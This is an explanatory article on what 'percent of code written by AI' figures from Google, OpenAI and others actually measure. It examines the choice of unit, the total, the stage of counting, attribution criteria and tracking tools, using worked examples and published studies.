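# What "percent of code written by AI" measures in the figures from Google and OpenAI

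## The two claims and the choices behind any percentage of code

Several technology companies now state what percentage of their code AI writes. This percentage, or AI share, is the amount of code that someone credits to AI divided by the total amount of code considered. Two widely quoted examples date from April 2026, one from Google and the other from a talk by the president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

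Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave Google's figure on April 22, 2026 at a conference for its cloud customers. In the transcript of the *Google Cloud Next '26 Opening Keynote [ASL]* (2026), Pichai said that nearly 75% of "all new code at Google" was "AI generated and approved by engineers". The share had been 50% the previous fall.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told startup founders that over the course of December AI coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", according to the transcript of his talk, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). He was speaking at an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital held on April 20, according to the firm's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). After the video came out on April 30, news outlets turned this into a figure for OpenAI. A typical headline was The Next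 Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

Neither speaker defined the percentage. This matters because code passes through several people and several versions before it reaches a product, and a company can count the AI-written share at any point in that process.

### How code gets into a product

Source code is the text that programmers write in a programming language and that a computer translates into a program. A codebase is all the source code that a company or project keeps at a given time. New code is only what engineers add during a stated period. Pichai's 75% is a share of new code, so even on the most generous reading it does not mean that AI wrote three quarters of the software Google runs, much of which is older than AI coding tools.

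Text gets into a file in four main ways. An engineer can type it, or paste it from another file, a website or a chat with an AI. A code completion tool suggests the next words or lines while the engineer types, and a suggestion that the engineer inserts is called an accepted suggestion. A coding agent takes a task described in ordinary words, then edits files, runs programs and corrects its own work, so the engineer may type no code at all.

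Brockman told the founders about a systems engineer at OpenAI who had got no value from several earlier models. The engineer gave a newer model the design document for a complicated optimization and went to sleep, expecting to pass the document to a team the next day for a week's work. By morning the model had written a first version, run it, found it slow, measured where the time went, and revised it several times. The model worked as an agent, with nobody accepting or rejecting suggestions line by line, so a measure built for code completion would miss most of what it did.

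Companies moved from suggestions to agents quite recently, so it is risky to compare a newer AI share with an older one, even within a single firm. Anthropic began the move in 2025, according to its *When AI builds itself*. Until then, its Claude models suggested code for engineers to copy and paste; after that, they could also run code.

### One small change, from request to merge

Suppose that the sign-up form of an online shop rejects phone numbers with spaces in them, and someone files a request to fix this. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

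An engineer picks up the request and asks a chatbot which file contains the rule for phone numbers. This kind of help, which contributes no code, is common. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, analysed 1,110 free-text answers that Google engineers gave in the third quarter of 2025 about AI tools in their work. Most of the answers concerned code generation, information seeking, code review and testing. An AI that finds information or comments on a colleague's code may add no lines to the product. If the shop counts tasks in which AI played some part, this request already qualifies, but it adds nothing yet to a count of lines written by AI.

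The engineer then types 8 lines and pastes 4 more from another form on the site. Along the way the completion tool suggests 10 lines, of which the engineer accepts 4. The remaining job is to write tests, short programs that feed sample phone numbers to the form and check what comes out. The engineer gives this to a coding agent, which adds 24 lines. The shop could count here in two places. AI has suggested 34 lines altogether, and 28 of them are in the files. (Agents blur this distinction. The agent's 24 lines went straight into the files, and the example treats them as accepted because the engineer kept the result.)

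The engineer reads over the tests, finds that 4 of the agent's lines repeat an existing check, and deletes them. This kind of cleanup is now ordinary work. Balahan and Seroter (2026) of Google write in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* that people must read generated code, clean it up and verify that it does what they want. The engineer then makes a commit, which is a saved set of edits in the project's history. Commits are a convenient place to count code because the history keeps the text of each one. But the history does not necessarily show where each line came from, since an accepted suggestion and a typed line look the same once they are in the file.

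Next the engineer submits a change for review. A change is one self-contained set of edits, which may contain several commits. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, calls it a pull request, and Google calls it a change list. A colleague reads the change and notices that the new rule mishandles numbers with a country code. The engineer rewrites 6 of the AI's lines by hand, and the colleague approves the change. If the engineer had passed the complaint back to the agent instead, the AI's part would have stayed the same or grown.

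Code review seems to change more code than it used to. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The abstract does not report what share of code AI wrote, but the result is a reason to expect that share to differ when counted before and after review, perhaps more so at firms that rely on agents.

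Approval is also the one step that Pichai's sentence mentions. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* described this as review by human developers, which is slightly weaker, because a reviewer can also send a change back. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) left approval out. If Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) is accurate, Brockman made a comparable point about OpenAI, that a human is responsible for all the code the company merges. Both remarks are informative about responsibility and safeguards but not very informative about authorship, since an engineer can approve a change after rewriting half of it or after altering nothing. Where every change needs approval, code that people typed must be approved too.

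After approval, the engineer merges the change into the shared codebase. Anthropic's best-known figure measures code at this stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Merged code must still be released before it reaches users. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, discussing an earlier Google figure of 25%, notes that Google relies heavily on automated tests and cautious release methods. The release methods include canarying, which gives a new version to a small share of users or machines first, and feature flags, which let a company keep merged code turned off.

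Six months later another engineer simplifies the form and deletes 6 of the lines that a person typed. The AI's lines all survive. Counting lines throughout, and crediting each line to whoever or whatever last wrote it, the shop could report any of these:

| When the shop counts | AI lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 34 | 46 | 74% |
| Accepted | 28 | 40 | 70% |
| Committed | 24 | 36 | 67% |
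| Merged | 18 | 36 | 50% |
| Still present six months later | 18 | 30 | 60% |

Different invented details would have moved the share in other directions, so later counts are not always lower. Someone could also mix stages by accident. If one of the shop's systems logs suggestions and another logs merges, they may divide the 34 suggested lines by the 36 merged ones and report an AI share of 94%, although a person wrote half of the merged lines.

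### Five questions for any AI share

The table varies only the moment of counting. The shop made other choices too, when it settled on lines and when it decided that a rewritten line belongs to the person who rewrote it. Anyone who publishes an AI share has to answer five questions, whether or not the answers appear next to the number:

1. What unit does the company count: characters, lines, commits or whole changes?
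2. What makes a unit count as AI-written: that AI produced all of it, most of it, or had some part in it?
3. What total does the company divide by: all new code, only the code from engineers who use AI tools, or something narrower?
4. At what stage does it count: when a tool suggests the code, when an engineer accepts it, at the commit, at the merge, or later, among the lines that remain?
5. Whose code does the count cover, and over which period?

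Published figures differ on these points. MobileSyrup describes a goal at Meta, the owner of Facebook, that was measured in code changes, and a change can be one line long or a thousand. On the second question, the wording of a claim is often the only clue. Google earlier wrote that AI "helps generate" 30% of its new code, while Pichai later described code as "AI generated". A reader cannot tell whether the company changed its rule or only its phrasing. The rule for crediting code to a person or an AI (its attribution) can be looser still. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code. An engineer who accepted two suggestions in a long file could reasonably count that file as significantly assisted or not.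 The survey covered code that people "committed or contributed", so it may also differ from Google's figure on the fourth question.

Pichai roughly answers the third question with "all new code", and he answers half of the fifth, since the code is Google's. He doesn't specify the unit or the rule for attribution. "Approved" suggests that the code was counted at or after review, though Pichai may have meant only to describe how Google works. "Today" could cover a week or a quarter.

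Brockman's remark is less specific. He said "your code" to a room of founders from many companies and did not specify a total, unit or stage. The Next Web's report set out two readings of the 80%: that AI writes 80% of the lines committed to OpenAI's codebase, or that AI has some part, down to autocomplete, in 80% of the coding work. These readings can give very different percentages for the same work. An engineer who accepts one suggested line in each of ten changes and types everything else has an AI share of 100% if the company counts changes in which AI played a part, and perhaps 2% if it counts lines. Brockman said of OpenAI's own code, in a podcast interview quoted by Farnam Street, that "it's hard to know what percent is not" AI-written.

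## Units and totals: how the same work gives different percentages

Changing either the unit or the total can shift the AI share by tens of percentage points, even when the code and its authors stay the same.

### What each unit counts

The smallest unit in common use is the character, meaning a letter, digit, space or punctuation mark. Google measures code completion in characters. Long names and comments raise the character count without making the program do anything more, and AI seems to write more comments than people do. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated files on GitHub with matched human-written files from the same projects and found a higher proportion of comments in the AI-generated files.

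Lines are easier to count, because Git, the program most projects use to track their history, reports how many lines each commit adds and deletes. Git has no separate category for altered lines, so when an engineer corrects one digit, it reports one deleted line and one added line. A company may therefore credit the whole line to whoever corrected the digit.

Some code takes many lines but little thought. Boilerplate, the near-identical code that a language or framework requires in file after file, is one example, and tests are often long and repetitive. A team that uses agents for both will report a high AI share by lines even if people write all the difficult parts. Reformatting also adds lines. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows an AI model splitting a one-line statement across three lines without changing what it did.

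Moved code is harder to handle. If an engineer moves a 200-line function to another file, a basic count shows 200 lines deleted and 200 added, and the engineer appears to have written the function. Git looks for moved text only if the person counting turns on that option. The algorithm Git uses to compare two versions of a file also affects the count slightly. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier research in which switching the algorithm altered the count of changed lines in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits.

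Most line counts include only added lines. Removing obsolete code can take days of careful work, but an engineer who removes 600 lines and adds none contributes nothing to the total.

"Edit" has no standard meaning. Ziftci and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Changing 31 to 63 takes two edits, however long the surrounding line is. Deletions count as much as additions, so removing code also adds to the count.

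A company can also count the files that AI changed, but this is crude. A one-word correction counts as much as a complete rewrite, and a small job such as renaming something can change 300 files if they all refer to it.

The number of commits depends heavily on habit. One engineer may save a commit every twenty minutes and another only at the end of the day. Some tools commit generated code automatically. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports 385,668 commits marked as generated by Replit, an online coding service, and attributes the high number to its automatic commits. Many teams squash each change when they merge it, combining all its commits into one. If nine of those commits came from humans and one from an agent, somebody has to decide whether the combined commit counts as AI's.

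Whole changes match how teams review work, but their size depends on how people divide it. In the Google project that Ziftci and colleagues describe, converting one set of ID numbers took 16,406 edits in 28 changes, and converting another took 22,822 edits in 185 changes. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google software that splits very large changes into smaller ones and sends them to different reviewers. A single job for an AI model can therefore become many changes.

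### Ten changes in one week

In an invented example, a team merges ten changes in a week. Four come from agents, who make 5 commits, touch 30 files, add 1,900 lines of about 30 characters each and delete 100 lines. The other six come from people, who make 15 commits, touch 20 other files, add 300 lines of about 45 characters each and delete 600 lines, because one of their changes retires an old feature.

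| Unit | Agents | People | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Changes | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Files touched | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Lines added or deleted | 2,000 | 900 | 69% |
| Characters added | 57,000 | 13,500 | 81% |
| Lines added | 1,900 | 300 | 86% |

The AI share ranges from 25% to 86%, and every row is correct. The share by characters is lower than the share by added lines only because people wrote longer lines than the agents did. Counting net growth, meaning additions minus deletions, would give an AI share of 120%, because the agents contributed 1,800 lines and the people minus 300, for a total of 1,500. Net growth is a reasonable way to describe a codebase, but it makes no sense as a basis for shares.

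The gap between 40% and 86% comes from the size of the changes. An average agent change adds 475 lines here and an average human change adds 50, so the agents' changes are 9.5 times as large. In general:

AI lines ÷ human lines = (AI changes ÷ human changes) × (average AI size ÷ average human size)

In the example, 4/6 × 9.5 gives about 6.3, which is 1,900 divided by 300. The rule also converts shares of lines into shares of changes. Suppose a company reports that AI wrote 75% of its new lines, or three lines for every human one. If the average AI change is three times as large as the average human change, AI made half of the changes. If it is 9.5 times as large, AI made only 24% of them. Converting a published AI share from one unit to another therefore requires knowing how large AI's changes are compared with people's.

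### How large AI's contributions are

Most studies of individual commits find that agents make larger commits than people do. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked at GitHub projects that had adopted coding agents. The median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. The largest quarter of AI-assisted commits each added at least 114 lines, compared with at least 41 for the largest quarter of human commits. AI-assisted commits also deleted slightly more lines, with a median of 7 compared with 5.

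Medians describe typical commits, but a share of lines depends on averages, which a few enormous commits can dominate. Robbes and colleagues also examined a random sample of 790 commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median commit added 70 lines and the average was 3,743. The largest added 1.6 million lines, more than half of the sample's total. A commit of that size probably contains data or copied files. Anyone counting by line has to find such commits and decide how to treat them.

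The census by Khosravani and Mockus has the same problem on a smaller scale. They compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines and the human commits added a median of 28, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio of the averages was 8.1 because of a few outliers, one of which added 143,802 lines. If an agent made 40% of a team's commits, a size ratio of 1.9 would give it 56% of the lines and a ratio of 8.1 would give it 84%. The formula should use the averages, but with so few commits the result depends on which outliers are in the sample.

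Mao and colleagues, by contrast, found that commits with AI code touched fewer files and changed far fewer lines than comparable human commits. They identified AI code through comments in which programmers mentioned the tool they had used. Most of these programmers named general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so many were probably copying a function from a chat window. It's not surprising that this produces smaller commits than giving a whole task to an agent.

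Whole changes from agents also tend to be smaller than those from people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent changes with 5,081 merged human ones. The human changes were larger, with medium-sized differences in files touched and lines deleted and a small difference in lines added.

Agents make larger commits but smaller changes, perhaps because they finish in one commit a task that would take a person several. Consistent with this, Ogenrwot and Businge found that the typical human change contains more commits. But their totals seem to conflict with this, since they list 440,295 commits for the agents, about 18 per change, and fewer than 5 per change for people. A few agent changes with huge numbers of commits could explain the conflict, as could a difference in how the two sets of commits were collected. The studies also observe different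 agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenAI's agent Codex made 814,522 changes in the best-known collection but was named in only 843 commits. Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with 850,157 commits and 5,137 changes. A study of commits therefore covers Claude Code well but almost entirely misses Codex.

Rahman and colleagues followed the code that 2,794 merged changes added to 215 open-source projects, which allows a direct comparison of shares by changes and by lines. AI agents made 1,467 of the changes (53%) but added 265,421 of the 644,177 lines (41%), because the average agent change added about 180 lines and the average human change about 285. At that size ratio, if AI wrote 75% of the lines, it would have made 83% of the changes.

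So counting by lines raises AI's share in the invented team and lowers it in these projects. Without data on sizes, nobody can tell whether a company that reports lines has chosen the unit that gives AI the larger share.

The researchers chose projects with both agent and human changes and had only a sample of the human ones, so these figures don't estimate AI's share of open-source code in general. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives a rough sense of the difference. In 309 Python projects that agents had contributed to, agents opened 9,227 of 190,766 pull requests, or about 5%.

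### One Google project, several percentages

Google has published unusually detailed figures for AI's part in code migration, which means updating the same thing across a large codebase. The company had stored many ID numbers in a 32-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647, and some IDs were going to exceed that limit. Engineers had to find and change all the code that assumed the 32-bit format. Ziftci and colleagues describe a system in which software searched for this code each night and a version of Google's Gemini model rewrote the files. Developers checked and corrected the results, and made the changes by hand where the model had failed.

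Ziftci and colleagues describe a project in which AI did 36%, 69% or 74% of the work, depending on how it is counted. Three developers submitted 595 changes over twelve months. The model wrote 214 of them (36%) without any human editing, people edited the model's draft in 229 (38%), and people did everything in the other 152 (26%). Ziftci and colleagues count the mixed changes as the model's, so they report that it generated 74% of the changes. They also report that it made 69% of the edits (64,996 of 93,574).

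The 69% is a share of edits, including edits that were later undone. Ziftci and colleagues credit the model with the edit distance from the original file to its draft, and people with the distance from that draft to the final version. They ignore any versions in between as work in progress. Suppose the model adds 100 characters and a developer deletes 30 of them as unnecessary. The model has made 100 edits and the developer 30, so the AI share is 77%, although the model wrote all 70 characters that remain. Nikolov and colleagues write that in most cases people had to undo some of what the model had done.

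Google had earlier published a higher figure for the same kind of migration. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) reported that AI wrote 80% of the modifications in the merged changes. Nikolov and colleagues repeated the figure in 2025 and explained that Google compared the model's first version with the merged one, character by character, and that the other 20% includes AI text that people had edited. The difference between 80% and 69% may come from this method, or from the ID numbers and months that each report covers.

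Two more percentages from these reports measure how much of the AI's output was kept, though a headline could easily misreport them as the share of all code written by AI. Nikolov and Taneja write that more than 75% of the characters the model changed reached the codebase. In another project, which moved old tests to a newer version of the testing tool JUnit, about 87% of the AI-generated code was committed unchanged, according to Nikolov and colleagues. Both percentages are out of what the model produced, so they exclude code that people wrote from scratch. If a model writes 100 lines, engineers keep 87 of them, and people write another 913, then 87% of the AI's code was kept but the AI share is 8.7%.

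### New code and all code

Suppose a codebase has 100 million lines, none written by AI. It gains 1 million lines a month, AI writes 75% of them, and nobody deletes anything. After a year, AI has written 9 million of the codebase's 112 million lines, or 8%. The company can accurately say that AI writes 75% of its new code and that AI has written 8% of its whole codebase.

AI's share of all lines in the codebase rises slowly. At this rate it would reach half after 200 months, or nearly 17 years, and it could never pass 75%.

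Pichai's figure for new code rose from 50% to 75% in about half a year. It could rise that fast because it reflects only recent work. Nikolov and Taneja write that Google's codebase contains billions of lines, so a share of all its code could hardly have changed as quickly. Nikolov and colleagues put the advertising business alone at more than 500 million lines.

The 8% depends on the assumption that nobody deletes code. In a real codebase, growth of 1 million lines a month might come from 3 million additions and 2 million deletions. If AI still writes 75% of the additions, it writes 27 million lines over the year. If every deletion falls on code from before that year, all 27 million remain and AI has written 24% of the codebase. If every deletion falls on AI's new lines, only 3 million remain and AI's share of the codebase is 3%. The headline share of new code is 75% in both cases.

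"New" can also be misleading, because a rewritten line normally counts as an added one. In the JUnit project, Google's engineers used AI to modify more than 149,000 lines in 5,359 files over three months. A standard count treats all of these as new code, although the work updated old tests to a new format and added no features. Such migrations are useful, and some of Google's had stalled for years before AI tools made them practical. But a company that uses AI for many of them will report a higher AI share of new code even if people still write most of its new features.

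### What belongs in the total

A company that counts lines of new code must still decide which lines to include in the total. The next table uses the invented team's 2,200 added lines again. Each later row differs from the first in one way.

| What the team includes | AI lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten merged changes | 1,900 | 2,200 | 86% |
| Also 3,000 lines from a conventional generator | 1,900 | 5,200 | 37% |
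| Also an imported library of 8,000 lines | 1,900 | 10,200 | 19% |
| Also 1,000 lines of agents' throwaway scripts | 2,900 | 3,200 | 91% |
| Only the lines that remain after three months | 900 | 1,150 | 78% |

A conventional generator is a program that turns a short description into code by fixed rules, without AI. At Google, engineers use a format called protocol buffers to describe the data that a system exchanges, and a compiler then produces the code to handle that data in whichever programming language the team needs. Neither a person nor an AI model wrote this code in the ordinary sense. If the team includes it in the total but doesn't count it as AI-written, the AI share falls to 37%. If an agent ran the generator and the team credits the output to the agent, the share rises to 94%. Pichai's "all new code" may or may not include code from such generators.

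A person or agent who copies an imported library, meaning code from elsewhere, into a team's codebase may add tens of thousands of lines in a minute. Rahman and colleagues therefore removed imported and generated code from their data. They report removing at least 205,180 lines, 96% of them in human changes, with most of those in one bundled file. Putting these lines back lowers the agents' share of all added lines from 41% to about 32%, so a single file accounts for much of a nine-point difference across 215 projects. Large agent changes also affect the share. *Will It Survive?*, the earlier study by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), reports that one change supplied 42% of all the lines from the agent Devin. Without that change, the agents' share would fall from 41% to about 38%.

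Automated maintenance, by contrast, affects the share of changes but hardly affects the share of lines. Many projects use simple bots that update a library's version number whenever a new version comes out. If bots had added ten one-line changes to the invented team's week, the AI share by lines would still be 86%, but the share by changes would drop from 40% to 20%. Real projects show the same pattern. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of the changes that their data set listed as human and estimated that bots had made 21% of them, but bots had added just 676 of the 378,756 "human" lines. Excluding the bots would raise the agents' share of changes from 53% to roughly 58% and leave their share of lines unchanged.

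Khosravani and Mockus leave out commits by bots and count only projects with at least one commit they could attribute to AI. They report that AI's share of the remaining commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Both restrictions make the percentage higher than it would be for all commits in all projects.

The percentage also depends on which kinds of file are counted. Agents write plenty of text that is not program code, such as documentation and settings. In the sample of Claude Code commits that Robbes and colleagues examined, more commits changed files in Markdown, a format for text documents, than files in any programming language. A company would include these files if it counted everything in its codebase, but not if it counted only source code. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, excluding changes that added no source code only raised the agents' share of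 changes from 49% to 52%. The choice could make more difference when lines are counted, since an agent can write a long document very quickly.

Throwaway scripts are small programs written to check data, reproduce a fault or measure speed, and then discarded. Agents write many of them during a task. For instance, the model that worked overnight for OpenAI's engineer had to measure where its program was losing time, and any code it wrote only for that purpose may never have reached the codebase. A company that counts merged code leaves these scripts out. A company that takes its numbers from the logs of its AI tools may include them, and if it has no similar record of the scripts that people write and discard, its AI share will be too high. Pasted text raises a similar question for Google's code completion measure.

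Finally, a company can count code when engineers add it or count only what is left later. The table assumes that the team deletes 1,000 of the agents' lines and 50 of the human ones within three months, which lowers the AI share to 78%. In open-source projects, however, Rahman and colleagues found that later commits had changed or deleted 23% of the agents' lines and 30% of the human lines by the end of 2025, excluding imported and generated code. At those rates, the agents' share would rise from 41% of the lines added to about 43% of the lines still untouched. But the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI's share generally grows with time.

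The size of changes also affects these survival rates. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 human changes, one of which adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody touches them again. The reformatting modifies 91% of the human lines but only 1% of the human changes. If the company counts only untouched lines, the reformatting removes most of the human code from its total, although every feature that people built is still there.

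## What counts as written by AI

After choosing a unit and a total, a company must still decide how much AI involvement makes a line or a change count as AI-written. It also needs a way to measure that involvement, and every available method misses some AI code or credits AI with code that people wrote.

### From an open tool to an agent's whole change

The weakest criterion counts a change if an AI tool was open while someone worked on it. A stricter one requires the engineer to have accepted at least one suggestion. The next requires the merged change to still contain AI text, even if people edited it, and a stricter version requires some of that text to be unedited. The strictest criterion counts a change only if an agent produced all of it.

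The invented team from the previous section merged ten changes in a week, four from agents and six from people. Suppose all six people had an AI tool open and four of them each accepted a single one-line suggestion. Before merging, one deleted the line, another edited it, and the other two left theirs unchanged.

| What makes a change count | Changes | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool was open | 10 | 100% |
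| Someone accepted at least one piece of AI text | 8 | 80% |
| AI text remains, edited or not | 7 | 70% |
| AI text remains that nobody edited | 6 | 60% |
| An agent produced the whole change | 4 | 40% |

So 80% of the team's changes are AI-assisted and 40% are agent-authored. The choice of criterion matters much less here if the team counts lines. Even if all four suggested lines had survived, they would have raised AI's share of the 2,200 added lines only from 86.4% to 86.5%. (It would matter more if people had heavily edited the agents' drafts.)

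Having an AI tool open while coding is poor evidence that the AI wrote the code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In 25% of the sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent to understand code, look for bugs or run Git commands. Across all sessions, 18.2% of requests were about understanding existing code and 12.1% were about creating new code.

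Researchers and toolmakers differ in how they classify code written partly by AI and partly by people. Mao and colleagues call code AI-generated if AI produced all of it and AI-involved if it may include people's work. They write that separating the purely AI-generated code in real codebases is "difficult if not impossible". Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, labels each line as Tab (its code completion), Agent or Human, and has no label for a line that AI wrote and a person then corrected. The startup Entire has a mixed label, but applies it to whole commits.

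### Logs and signatures

A code editor can record where text comes from as it appears. According to a reply in *Details on AI Code Tracking API*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, the editor tags each edit as AI-generated or manual and adds up the lines when the engineer commits. Customers can download the totals for each commit through Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, which separates code completion, code from the chat-based tool Composer, and everything else. Logging is the best way to measure code completion, which leaves no explicit trace in a project's history, as Robbes and colleagues point out.

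The log covers only what happens in that editor, and Cursor calculates its totals only for the project at the top level of the folder that the engineer has open. It is also unclear how Cursor classifies AI lines that a person later edits. In *[Technical Question] AI Code Tracking API's Core Data Mechanism*, another forum thread, a customer asked whether changing one character of an AI line turns it into a human line. The reply was that Cursor tracks code on the engineer's own computer and tracks later human edits "in the same way". The customer asked again how Cursor classifies such a line and got no reply in the thread.

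Logs can also contain mistakes. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), the usage reports for its AI tool Copilot had always shown zero suggested lines for the command-line version. Older versions could also count the same edit twice, once when the tool suggested it and once when the user accepted it. GitHub announced fixes for both in July 2026, so a company that relied on these reports may see its numbers jump or fall that summer even if its engineers did not change how they work.

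Outsiders have no access to such logs, so they usually look for signatures. Many agents add a "Co-authored-by" line with their name to the commit message. Others commit from their own account or add a tag to the developer's name. Some leave only a settings file in the project, which suggests that somebody uses the tool but doesn't show which code it wrote. Khosravani and Mockus searched for all of these. Searching only for commits from Claude Code's own account would have found 28,154 of the 850,157 Claude Code commits they identified, or 3.3%. In their data from December 2024, 92,276 projects contained Copilot settings files, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any trace of Copilot. Developers can also turn signatures off, so a count of signed commits gives a minimum.

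An AI signature on a commit can be wrong, so a count of signatures isn't even a safe minimum. In 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began naming Copilot as co-author of commits even when the developer had not used it. Microsoft reversed this in version 1.119 after complaints, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. The false credits stay in a project's history unless somebody removes them. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove one from a project hosted by 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards.

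A correct signature shows that an agent took part, but not how much it wrote. Typo's *AI Coding Impact* attributes a whole pull request to AI if any of its commits names an AI tool as co-author, however small that commit.

### Snapshots and the three percentages in SWE-chat

Some tools save the state of the files before and after an agent works and credit the difference to the agent. Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, does this after every edit or command that the agent runs. It records any changes between the agent's runs as human work. When the engineer commits, Git AI attaches a note that lists which lines came from which agent session. This method tracks the agent's work precisely, but code that an engineer pastes from a chatbot between two runs would presumably count as human.

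Keeping the credit attached to the right line is harder. Engineers often combine, reorder or rewrite commits before merging, which replaces the commits that the notes refer to. Git AI repairs its notes after each of these operations, usually within a tenth of a second, though it lists a few known gaps, such as renaming a file with Git's own command.

Entire also takes snapshots, but its makers are more pessimistic about tracking lines over the long term. Danjou explains in *How Entire works under the hood* that it captures the engineer's own edits each time the engineer sends a request, before the agent starts. Entire keeps these snapshots outside the project's normal history and writes a permanent record with the attribution once the engineer commits (Scarlett, 2026). After that, it tracks only the commit. Its makers argue that lines shift, split and merge with their neighbours, so keeping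 a permanent owner for each one would require repairs everywhere that history changes. As a result, Entire still shows a line as AI when somebody looks it up, even if a person corrected it inside an AI commit.

SWE-chat, which its researchers first released in April 2026, uses Entire's records. The researchers define three percentages:

- Agent-authored percentage = agent lines that survive into the commit ÷ all committed lines
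- Coding efficiency = agent lines that survive into the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced, including those it later rewrote
- Code survival rate = agent lines that survive into the commit ÷ agent lines present when the agent had finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then rewrites 25 of them. It has produced 125 lines, and 100 remain when it finishes. The engineer deletes 30 of these, rewrites 10 by hand and adds 50 new ones, so the commit contains 60 lines from the agent and 60 from the engineer. The agent-authored percentage is 60/120, or 50%. Coding efficiency is 60/125, or 48%, and the survival rate is 60/100, or 60%. Only the agent-authored percentage measures AI's share of the commit, because the other two exclude the lines that the engineer added.

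To calculate efficiency and survival, Baumann and colleagues replayed every file edit the agent made, in order, and tagged each line as already present or written by the agent. They then compared the result with the committed file. A line survives only if the engineer leaves it unchanged, so if the engineer corrects even a spelling mistake, the line no longer counts as the agent's.

In the September 2026 version of the data, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines on average. They wrote at least 99% of the code in 41.1% of the sessions, none of it in 25.0%, and a share in between in the remaining 33.9%. The average appears to be taken over sessions, so a session with ten lines would count as much as one with ten thousand, and the agents' share of all committed lines could be quite different.

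| Sessions | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and person both wrote code | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Agent wrote at least 99% | 65.0% | 69.9% |
| Both groups together | 59.4% | 65.4% |

Before committing, people threw away about 30% of all the code the agents produced, which was most of the lost code. The agents themselves rewrote about another 8%. Baumann and colleagues note that the users in the second row may have checked the code less carefully, so their higher rates don't necessarily mean the code was better.

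These rates are probably too high for agents' work in general, since Entire stores a session only when it leads to a commit, and developers abandon some sessions. The rates could also be too low, because a person may delete an agent's line and put a version of it somewhere else. This error seems small, since Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that the code did not reappear in any form in 92 of them. They could link only 47.7% of sessions to code clearly enough for these calculations.

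The sample also changes quickly. Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the April version. By September, the data had more than three times as many sessions and covered 707 projects instead of 205, while Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%. Agents may have improved, but the change in developers and agents could also explain some of the rise in efficiency. All the developers had chosen to record their sessions in public, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own codebase.

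### How Claude Code's metrics match sessions to merged lines

Anthropic sells Claude Code to other companies with a dashboard that estimates how much of their merged code it helped write. The company has published the rules in some detail, which makes the dashboard one of the better-documented commercial methods. Each time a team merges a pull request, the system does the following:

1. It extracts the lines that the pull request adds.
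2. It finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it.
3. It puts the lines into a standard form by trimming spaces, making quotation marks uniform and converting everything to lower case.
4. It compares the added lines with what Claude Code wrote in those sessions, and counts the matches and the total.

Only "effective" lines count, meaning lines with more than three characters that contain something other than brackets or trivial punctuation. The system skips several kinds of files that programs usually generate, including protocol buffer output, and any line over 1,000 characters. If a developer's rewrite differs by more than 20% from what Claude Code wrote, the code does not count as written by Claude Code.

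Anthropic describes the results as deliberately conservative and an underestimate, which is plausible for the count of lines. If a pull request takes a month to merge, the system ignores sessions from its first week. It also leaves out work that engineers do through Anthropic's pay-per-use interface or with other companies' tools. But it may count some human-written lines as Claude Code's, because a person may type a short, common line such as "return result" in a file where Claude Code has written the same thing. Anthropic says that it uses "multiple strategies" to match lines but doesn't describe them, so it's hard to tell how often this happens.

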